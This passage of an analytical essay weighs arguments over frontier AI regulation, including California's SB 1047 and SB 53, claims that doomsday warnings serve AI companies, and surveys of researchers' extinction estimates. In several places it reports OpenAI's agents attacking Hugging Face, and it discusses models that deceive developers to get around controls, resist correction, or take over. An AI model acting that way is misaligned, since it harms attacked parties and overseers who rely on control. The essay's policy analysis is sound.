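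Vance complained that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, means "endless legal compliance costs" for small firms, and that some simply block European users. Because some compliance costs are fixed, they take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Legal work costing $500,000 is 10% of revenue for a startup with $5 million in sales, but 0.1% for a company with $500 million. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps in Google's app store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Losing some of those apps may not have mattered much, but the fall in new ones is hard to dismiss. The GDPR applies to almost everybody, however, and an AI law that exempts small firms need not have the same effect.

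### Huang on the doomers

Jensen Huang has made the industry's case most forcefully. He led Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, for 33 years, until the resignation reported in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026). In the weeks after Coxon's post, he gave a series of interviews about AI doom. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0% and calling Altman and Amodei "irresponsible" for their "doomsday narratives".

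On Ezra Klein's podcast, Huang said that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Hinton himself calls such figures a "wild guess". Huang's own figure of 0% has the same weakness. Huang also argued that the predictions "are hurtful" because they might, for example, scare young people away from college, and that the people who make them have a "literally horrible" track record.

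Huang wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm", and compares AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced. But cars are an awkward example for him, because waiting for actual harm meant many deaths, and much of the later improvement came with regulation. About 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Congress passed the first national vehicle safety law in 1966.

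Jensen Huang is less hostile to safety than his remarks about doomers suggest. In the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, he calls for development "as fast as we can", but in the same sentence he added "not faster than we should". Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, reports that he would close labs whose experiments are unsafe and that he brought up civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Most recently, in London in mid-October, he said he would stop supplying chips to a customer building unsafe AI, though Nvidia would talk to the customer first. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) adds that he still thought current fears were overblown and that Nvidia would give $250 million over five years to AI safety research in Britain.

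Nvidia had a commercial interest in all this. Hong points out that fast development and software that guards against rogue agents both sell chips. In late September Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which isolates agents from files and networks they don't need and stops any that try to break out. The company said the platform could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### What California's bills required

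California's SB 1047 is a good test of the accelerationists' claims because opponents made specific predictions about it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, undergo an independent audit every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

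OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the AI safety bill SB 1047, that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that it would hurt academics, small companies and open models, which anyone can download and modify. Some startup investors warned that founders could go to prison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and signed a lighter law, SB 53, exactly a year later.

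| Opponents' warning about SB 1047 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies would struggle to comply | Covered only models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Full duties only for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Founders could go to prison for mistakes in safety statements | Civil penalties; legislators had removed an earlier perjury clause | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
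| A compulsory "kill switch" would make open models unsafe to build on | Shutdown duty only for copies the developer controls | No shutdown duty |

The warning about prison was weak even before the amendment, because perjury means knowingly making a false statement, not making a mistake. The prediction that developers would leave California was also doubtful. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so a developer could not have avoided it by moving to Texas.

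Li's concern about open models was much better founded. Under SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for modified versions of its model unless someone used a great deal of computing power and money to modify it. A company such as Meta would have had to take reasonable care over versions that other people made from a model it could not withdraw. Its lawyers might well have advised it to stop releasing its largest models, which would have hurt startups that used them, even though the law did not apply to those startups.

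Newsom himself objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3% of the bill's threshold. This is the best evidence in this episode for the claim that early rules fit the technology badly. SB 1047 would have allowed a state agency to change the threshold from 2027, but even with annual updates it could have been a year out of date.

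After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to recommend a better approach. Their report favoured transparency, and SB 53 largely follows it. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It drops the vetoed bill's annual audit and duty of reasonable care, and developers do not need permission to release a model.

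Some opponents of SB 1047 still objected to SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs acknowledged that it made allowances for startups, but complained that it regulated how companies develop AI and risked entrenching the largest ones. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with European or federal arrangements instead, so that developers would not face different rules in every state. That concern is reasonable, but it supports a national law at least as much as it supports having no law.

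### SB 53's effects so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is little evidence about its effects. Developers send their incident reports to the state confidentially, and the first public summary is not due until 2027.

SB 53 has most clearly changed what developers publish. Several already had voluntary safety frameworks, so writing one took little extra work, but they can now be fined for breaking their commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, since developers with vague frameworks have fewer commitments they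 can be fined for breaking.

There is no sign that SB 53 slowed frontier development, and by September 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown. This is only modest evidence against the more dramatic predictions about regulation, because those predictions were about a much stricter bill. Nobody can observe how fast the same companies would have moved without SB 53.

SB 53 also did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face in July, and it may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack as a critical safety incident. The law's definition covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack injured nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers would have to determine whether the July attack meets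 those conditions. A law can be cheap to comply with because it requires little, and here the evidence supports SB 53's critics on the safety side more than it supports the accelerationists.

### How good are the replies?

Supporters first reply that these laws bind a handful of frontier developers and leave ordinary businesses alone. This is clear from the text of SB 1047 and SB 53. The bank with the refund agent could have revenue of several billion dollars and still have no duties under SB 53, because it has not trained a frontier model. Its vendor could pass on the cost of a fine, but $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer with full duties, so the effect on the bank would be small. Some other laws do cover ordinary businesses. The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and it classes a system that an ordinary bank uses to score loan applicants in Europe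 as high-risk.

Another reply is that companies invest more readily when they know the rules. The best evidence comes from medical devices. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to American regulators waited about seven months, or 34%, longer for approval than the company that followed it. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but fell substantially once the regulator published objective guidelines. The study also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which supports Vance's complaint. These findings show that clear rules are better than unclear ones when a company needs approval anyway, but they can't show that clear rules are better than none. Frontier developers in California need no approval.

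The most ambitious reply is the Porter hypothesis. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School and Claes van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental regulation can prompt companies to innovate, and that the savings may exceed the cost of complying. A factory that has to cut its waste, for instance, may discover it has been throwing away expensive chemicals. They thought this would happen only if rules set a goal and left companies free to choose how to reach it.

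Economists soon objected that a company should not need a law to make it pursue profitable innovations. They now distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that regulation prompts some innovation, from a strong one, that the innovation more than offsets the cost of the regulation. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec et al., 2013) reviewed two decades of studies and found fairly clear support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong one. Nearly all of this research concerns pollution, where a regulator can measure emissions. SB 53 lets developers choose their methods, as Porter would want, but it sets no level of safety for them to reach. Nvidia's safety platform is an innovation that responds to a safety problem, but the company presented it as an answer to rogue agents, not to a law. The hypothesis gives good reason to doubt that regulation always reduces innovation, but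 only weak support for expecting an AI safety law to pay for itself.

### Why an ordinary company takes sides

None of the Californian rules applied to the bank, but the argument may still have given a manager there a low opinion of governance. One reason is that the manifesto's list of enemy ideas puts "existential risk" next to "risk management", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, but some of these terms are also the names of company departments. Banks used risk management to prevent fraud long before anyone worried about superintelligence. A manager who accepts the whole list has a reason to distrust the colleague who tests the refund agent.

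Politicians encourage the same mistake when they set safety against opportunity in their speeches. At the bank, testing for impostors helps make the agent worth deploying, because an agent that gives refunds to thieves loses the bank money. News coverage also tends to call every measure "AI regulation", so a manager who hears that a safety bill would crush startups may not learn that it applied only to models costing over $100 million to train.

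Oldenburg and Papyshev help to explain why the public argument leaves so little room for ordinary governance. They compare the manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination. They find that each text treats AI's future as largely fixed unless society adopts the remedy it proposes: free markets, a global "off switch", or a transfer of power to marginalised communities. Routine testing and monitoring look trivial beside any of these. But the study examines only one text from each camp and does not trace how such ideas reach policymakers. The ideas may plausibly reach company managers too, but the study does not show this.

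Companies that back the opponents of frontier regulation may also be backing rules that affect them more. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang told a meeting hosted by King Charles in September that lawmakers should regulate products. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he prefers existing laws to new ones for AI. Newsom likewise complained that SB 1047 ignored where a system is used. There is a good case for this approach, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. But it moves the burden from the few companies that train frontier models to the many that use them in products, such as the bank with its refund agent.

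## The case that doomsday talk serves the AI companies

Accelerationists complain that warnings about AI hurt the industry, but other critics, many of them on the left, think the warnings help it. They accuse AI companies of using talk of extinction to advertise their products, to distract from the harm AI already does, or to get rules that keep competitors out.

These accusations often appear together. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, presents the warnings both as a bid for investment and as a fantasy that distracts from real damage. But each accusation depends on how a different audience reacts. Warnings work as advertising only if investors or customers decide that something so dangerous must be valuable and spend more on it. They work as a distraction only if the public or legislators pay less attention to present harms as they worry more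 about extinction. And they lead to regulatory capture only if legislators respond with rules that cost rivals more than they cost the company that asked for them.

A company would find it hard to do all three at once. Strict rules may put investors off, and a company that tells legislators its product could kill everyone risks encouraging the regulation it wants to avoid.

### Warnings as advertising

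Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that doomsday warnings help to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends them to. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and they will profit only if people use it throughout their work and private lives. Serazio thinks people will agree to that only if the technology seems extraordinarily good, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Such a technology could presumably handle everyday tasks like email too. He describes a warning as potentially "both alarmist and advertising", but doesn't accuse Coxon or Amodei of lying.

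The weak step in the argument is to treat danger as evidence of usefulness. The bank's refund agent was dangerous because it paid impostors, which is a reason not to buy it. Danger is a sign of ability only when the damage takes skill, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and even then the product is useful only to customers who want that skill.

Investors are a more likely audience for the warnings than customers. Two days after Coxon's resignation, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported that Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings, if anything, helped the companies. If AI is that dangerous, businesses and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. Singh also thought the publicity was just what a company would want before selling shares to the public, as Anthropic was about to do. But Naveen Sarma of S&P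 said that investors didn't care about an AI apocalypse. If he is right, the warnings can't be what attracts them.

Some investors expected the talk to backfire. Paul Kedrosky told Peck of a fear that it would lead the White House to take a stake in the companies, which would dilute everyone else's. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, acknowledged that AI shares fell in the days after the warnings. The fall is weak evidence of the warnings' effect, because share prices react to many other things.

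In his own research, Serazio studied more than 70 recent commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies seem to think that convenience sells better than fear when they advertise to ordinary customers.

### Warnings as a distraction

The complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms dates back at least to 2023, when an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and responds to it.

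Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of fighting the findings directly, and other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have found a new method, which is to talk up future dangers so that present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small, and so that only the makers of AI seem able to control it.

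The evidence that doomsday talk serves the AI companies is mostly a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission did not count the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

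The sequence doesn't show that fear of extinction weakened the act, and companies' complaints about red tape are a more obvious explanation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is at least as critical of the industry as Kayser-Bril, but it describes the Commission taking up companies' calls to "simplify" the act. The open letter of March 2023 was also an odd distraction, because it dealt with present harms and ordinary governance measures too.

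Lennard's version of the charge doesn't depend on what executives believe. She calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", and finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. But if Lichtenberg is right that this opposition made people more willing to listen to Coxon, anger about a present harm was adding to concern about extinction rather than competing with it.

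### The Zurich experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether doomsday talk distracts readers from the harms AI is already causing. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and they registered their hypotheses before each experiment.

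Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with the opening lines of each article, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

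Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

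The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising the capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction charge were right, the same headlines would also lower the ratings for immediate harms. The table gives the changes in those ratings, with P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. A low P value means a change that large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.

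| Rating of immediate harms | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (P < 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Only the drop in perceived impact in May fits the distraction charge, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a drop as large as May's is unlikely among people like the June participants. Those participants were all American, however, so Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the drop would recur in Britain.

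In June, participants also generally thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, and expected both to be about equally serious. Hoes cautiously concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

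These experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. But the participants read five headlines, not three years of news coverage. They could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislative committee with time for only one bill, a foundation with a fixed budget, or a company's board has to choose. If the bank's directors have one hour a year for AI and spend it discussing extinction, they may never get to the impostor tests.

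Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators, funders or executives. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, treats the effect on institutions as an open question. It discusses Hoes and Gilardi's result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

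For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that the industry influences policy by setting the agenda, which includes steering discussion towards some problems and away from others. News coverage gives companies plenty of opportunity to do this. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles about AI in which journalists quoted corporate sources far more than any others, and no civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted. But companies could use that influence to play down every kind of risk, and the interviewed experts described them promoting arguments against regulation.

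### Warnings as a route to regulatory capture

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established firms support strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep new competitors out. Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly, as any policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, a company that successfully lobbies to weaken a good safety law has also captured policy.

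David Sacks made the classic accusation on 14 October 2025, while he was still at the White House, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

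A week later Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that the company would prefer a single federal standard, and that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

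The exemption is a strong reply, because a law can hardly keep startups out of a market if its main duties don't apply to them. The point about customers is much weaker, because Anthropic could easily want startups that build products on its model to succeed while wanting rivals that train their own frontier models to fail.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were mostly worried about the opposite outcome, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought AI developers were not yet trying to protect their markets because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That reason is out of date, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August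 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

A former congressional staffer in the same study suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, because their competitors would then have to match it and the large companies would bear little cost. SB 53 fits this pattern fairly well, since several developers already had safety frameworks when it passed. But the rivals it binds are other very large companies, not the startups Sacks said he was defending.

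Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances of 27 mechanisms, from lobbying to ignoring existing laws. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Sacks's complaint about Anthropic resembles these justifications more than Anthropic's warnings do. The counts depend heavily on judgement, though. Each article had two annotators, who at first agreed completely on 21 articles and not at all on 35, and then settled their differences by discussion. The study also doesn't measure how often capture succeeds.

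The argument resumed in August 2026, when Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks replied that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the American offices that issue driving licences) and that companies would have to wait for approval of their models. Kahn sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

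Sacks's objection is much stronger against compulsory approval than against SB 53. A licence that every developer needed before releasing a model would be close to Stigler's example, and Altman suggested licensing the most capable models in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. Some of Anthropic's other positions also deserve Sacks's suspicion more than SB 53 does. Amodei opposes selling advanced American chips to China, and withholding them would hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. The proposal that frontier developers agree to limit their pace would be an agreement between competitors of a kind that is normally suspect under antitrust law. There may be good safety reasons for both, but legislators should check who would lose out.

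Legislators may find it difficult to write rules for AI without the industry's help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public can cause regulatory capture by accident. They know how little they understand about AI, so they ask experts, many of whom work for the companies that the rules would cover.

### Sincere warnings can still help the companies

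In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects all three charges as explanations of why companies issue warnings. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and points to Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom works for an AI company, whereas LeCun, who isn't worried, runs one worth $3 billion. Some insiders also risked a lot of money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, could have lost $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

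Alexander also shows that company leaders held these views before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. On a podcast in 2017, Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Amodei's 2026 proposal for pacing AI development is a more detailed version of the same idea.

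So Amodei clearly did not invent the danger to sell shares in 2026. Alexander adds that such a corporate plot would be "incredibly dumb", and investors who feared that the White House would take a stake in the companies would probably agree. His evidence is less helpful in explaining why a company publicises a belief at a particular moment, or why it supports one rule and not another.

However, most of the critics' arguments don't depend on a conspiracy. Kayser-Bril doubts that executives agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting, and Lennard thinks speculating about what they believe is a waste of time. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball thinks industry leaders cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it.

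Economists have a long-standing theory, called "bootleggers and Baptists", of how sincere campaigners end up helping people with less noble motives. The name comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers profited because nobody could buy a drink legally that day. The R Street Institute puts AI safety advocates in the role of the Baptists. The theory already assumes that these advocates are sincere, so proof of their sincerity doesn't refute it. Whether it applies depends on whether anyone is actually profiting from the rules they ask for.

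In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that sincere doomers also helped the companies, by overstating what AI could do. He says they wanted to slow AI down but sped it up, because announcing that AGI was close gave the companies free publicity, helped them grow rich on an unkept promise, and encouraged the White House to see language models as critical to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks this may be partly why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was so aggressive when Amodei resisted letting the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones.

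Part of this argument is out of date. In 2025 Marcus supported it with a list of things that language models could not do, and said he could hardly find a field in which they acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's revenue has also grown partly because of strong demand for its coding tools. Programmers can test those tools themselves, so they don't need predictions of extinction to persuade them that the tools work.

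But even accurate warnings could attract money and government interest, because telling people that AI will be extremely powerful also gives them a reason to want it. Marcus doesn't estimate how much of the investment came from the warnings, and much of it would surely have come without them. Alexander's history of Amodei fits this part of the argument well. Amodei was worried about superintelligence in 2013 and about an arms race in 2017, and later founded one of the leading companies in that race.

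## The case that the warnings are proportionate

People who think the warnings about AI are proportionate argue that concern is common among AI researchers, that most safety work is ordinary engineering, and that calling someone a "doomer" doesn't show where their argument goes wrong.

### What AI researchers believe

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group with ties to the AI safety community, led a large survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2024 round, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Alexander reports that over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

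AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method using the very similar 2023 round. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading conferences and journals. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants. About 15% of those contacted took part. If the team contacted as many people in 2024, the response rate that year was about 8%.

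*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of the 2023 survey, which randomly gave each person one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about the chance of AI advances causing extinction at all, the second about the chance of this happening because humans could not control AI, and the third about the chance of it happening within 100 years. The median answer was 5% for the first and third versions but 10% for the second. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the numbers are clearly rough.

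In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The 2024 figure of "over half" may therefore reflect a real rise in concern, or it may be little changed from the top of the 2023 range.

Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply. If those who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, and made up half of the replies, they would still be a third of all the researchers invited. AI Impacts also checked the 2023 answers of people who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5% too, so committed safety advocates can't explain the overall median.

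A mostly self-selected group can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event put the risk at 50.5% on average beforehand, compared with 16.2% for researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The wording and date also differed, so self-selection may explain only part of the gap.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The format of the question can also change the answers. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than answers given as percentages. AI Impacts replies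 that a researcher who really meant 0.0001% would probably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the people who entered 5% had good grounds for it.

AI Impacts accepts two other limits of its survey. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and many respondents may have had disempowerment in mind, so it is wrong to say that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of everyone dying. AI Impacts also accepts that researchers' forecasts are unreliable. These forecasts can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

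So the survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few campaigners, though it is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Advocates sometimes claim more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes "a broad consensus" that the threat of catastrophe needs addressing, but the figure it cites, 38% in 2023, is only a large minority. The 72% who wanted safety research to get more priority in 2024 are better support for the claim, though people can want that for many reasons.

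*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier developers and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, which somewhat weakens Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a survey in which over half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

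### What safety researchers work on

The second claim concerns the work itself. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases for AI papers that used forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed up 11 influential papers to find related work. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383 that focused on AI, were motivated by making it safe, and offered something useful beyond one narrow application.

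They sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk, several of which would be familiar to the bank testing its refund agent:

| Kind of risk | What it could mean at the bank |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | The agent misreads a question full of typing errors |
| Adversarial attacks | An impostor tricks the agent into paying a refund |
| Non-stationary distributions | Customers start asking about a product that didn't exist when staff tested the agent |
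| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why the agent approved a payment |

Noise and outliers were the most common subject of the 383 papers. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which covers agents that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and includes the papers on extinction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) says that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Roughly two-thirds of all 383 proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

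The review's method probably makes the field look more ordinary than it is. Searching for "robust" finds a lot of general machine-learning research, and the review leaves out most preprints and all of the online forums where people discuss extinction at length. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent work on AI agents.

A paper's subject doesn't reveal its author's motive either. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review gives training language models to follow instructions with human feedback as an example of influential work. Paul Christiano, who did much to develop that kind of training, is among the people most worried about an AI takeover. He also co-wrote one of the review's 11 starting papers, a 2016 paper on practical safety problems, with Amodei and others. The review is strong evidence that safety researchers don't mostly speculate about doomsday, but many who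 do practical work may still fear a catastrophe.

### What the label leaves unanswered

Defenders of the warnings complain that critics call people doomers instead of answering their arguments. If a tester reports that the bank's agent paid impostors in 6 of 200 attempts, calling the tester a doomer doesn't change that result. Defenders say that a critic who thinks Hinton or Bengio is wrong should likewise say which step of the argument fails. Marcus tries to do this, as do Barnett and colleagues.

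The complaint has limits, because most people can't check arguments about AI training themselves and have to decide whom to trust. A speaker's expertise and past judgement are relevant to that decision, but the label "doomer" describes neither. Defenders of the warnings can also respond to the speaker instead of the argument, as when Alexander brings up LeCun's AI company.

Defenders also think the label discourages people from raising problems. The Center for AI Safety kept its 2023 statement short because people found the most severe risks hard to talk about. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although Coxon had heard them express fear. This suggests that people in the industry worry about how they sound. But executives may soften their words to protect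 their company's reputation or avoid a lawsuit. The 1,324 employees who signed the July statement were also willing to speak publicly. The effect may be greater on a lone tester at a bank, without famous scientists on their side, but this is a guess.

### Christiano's warning

The most serious recent warning came from Christiano, who opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had also recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

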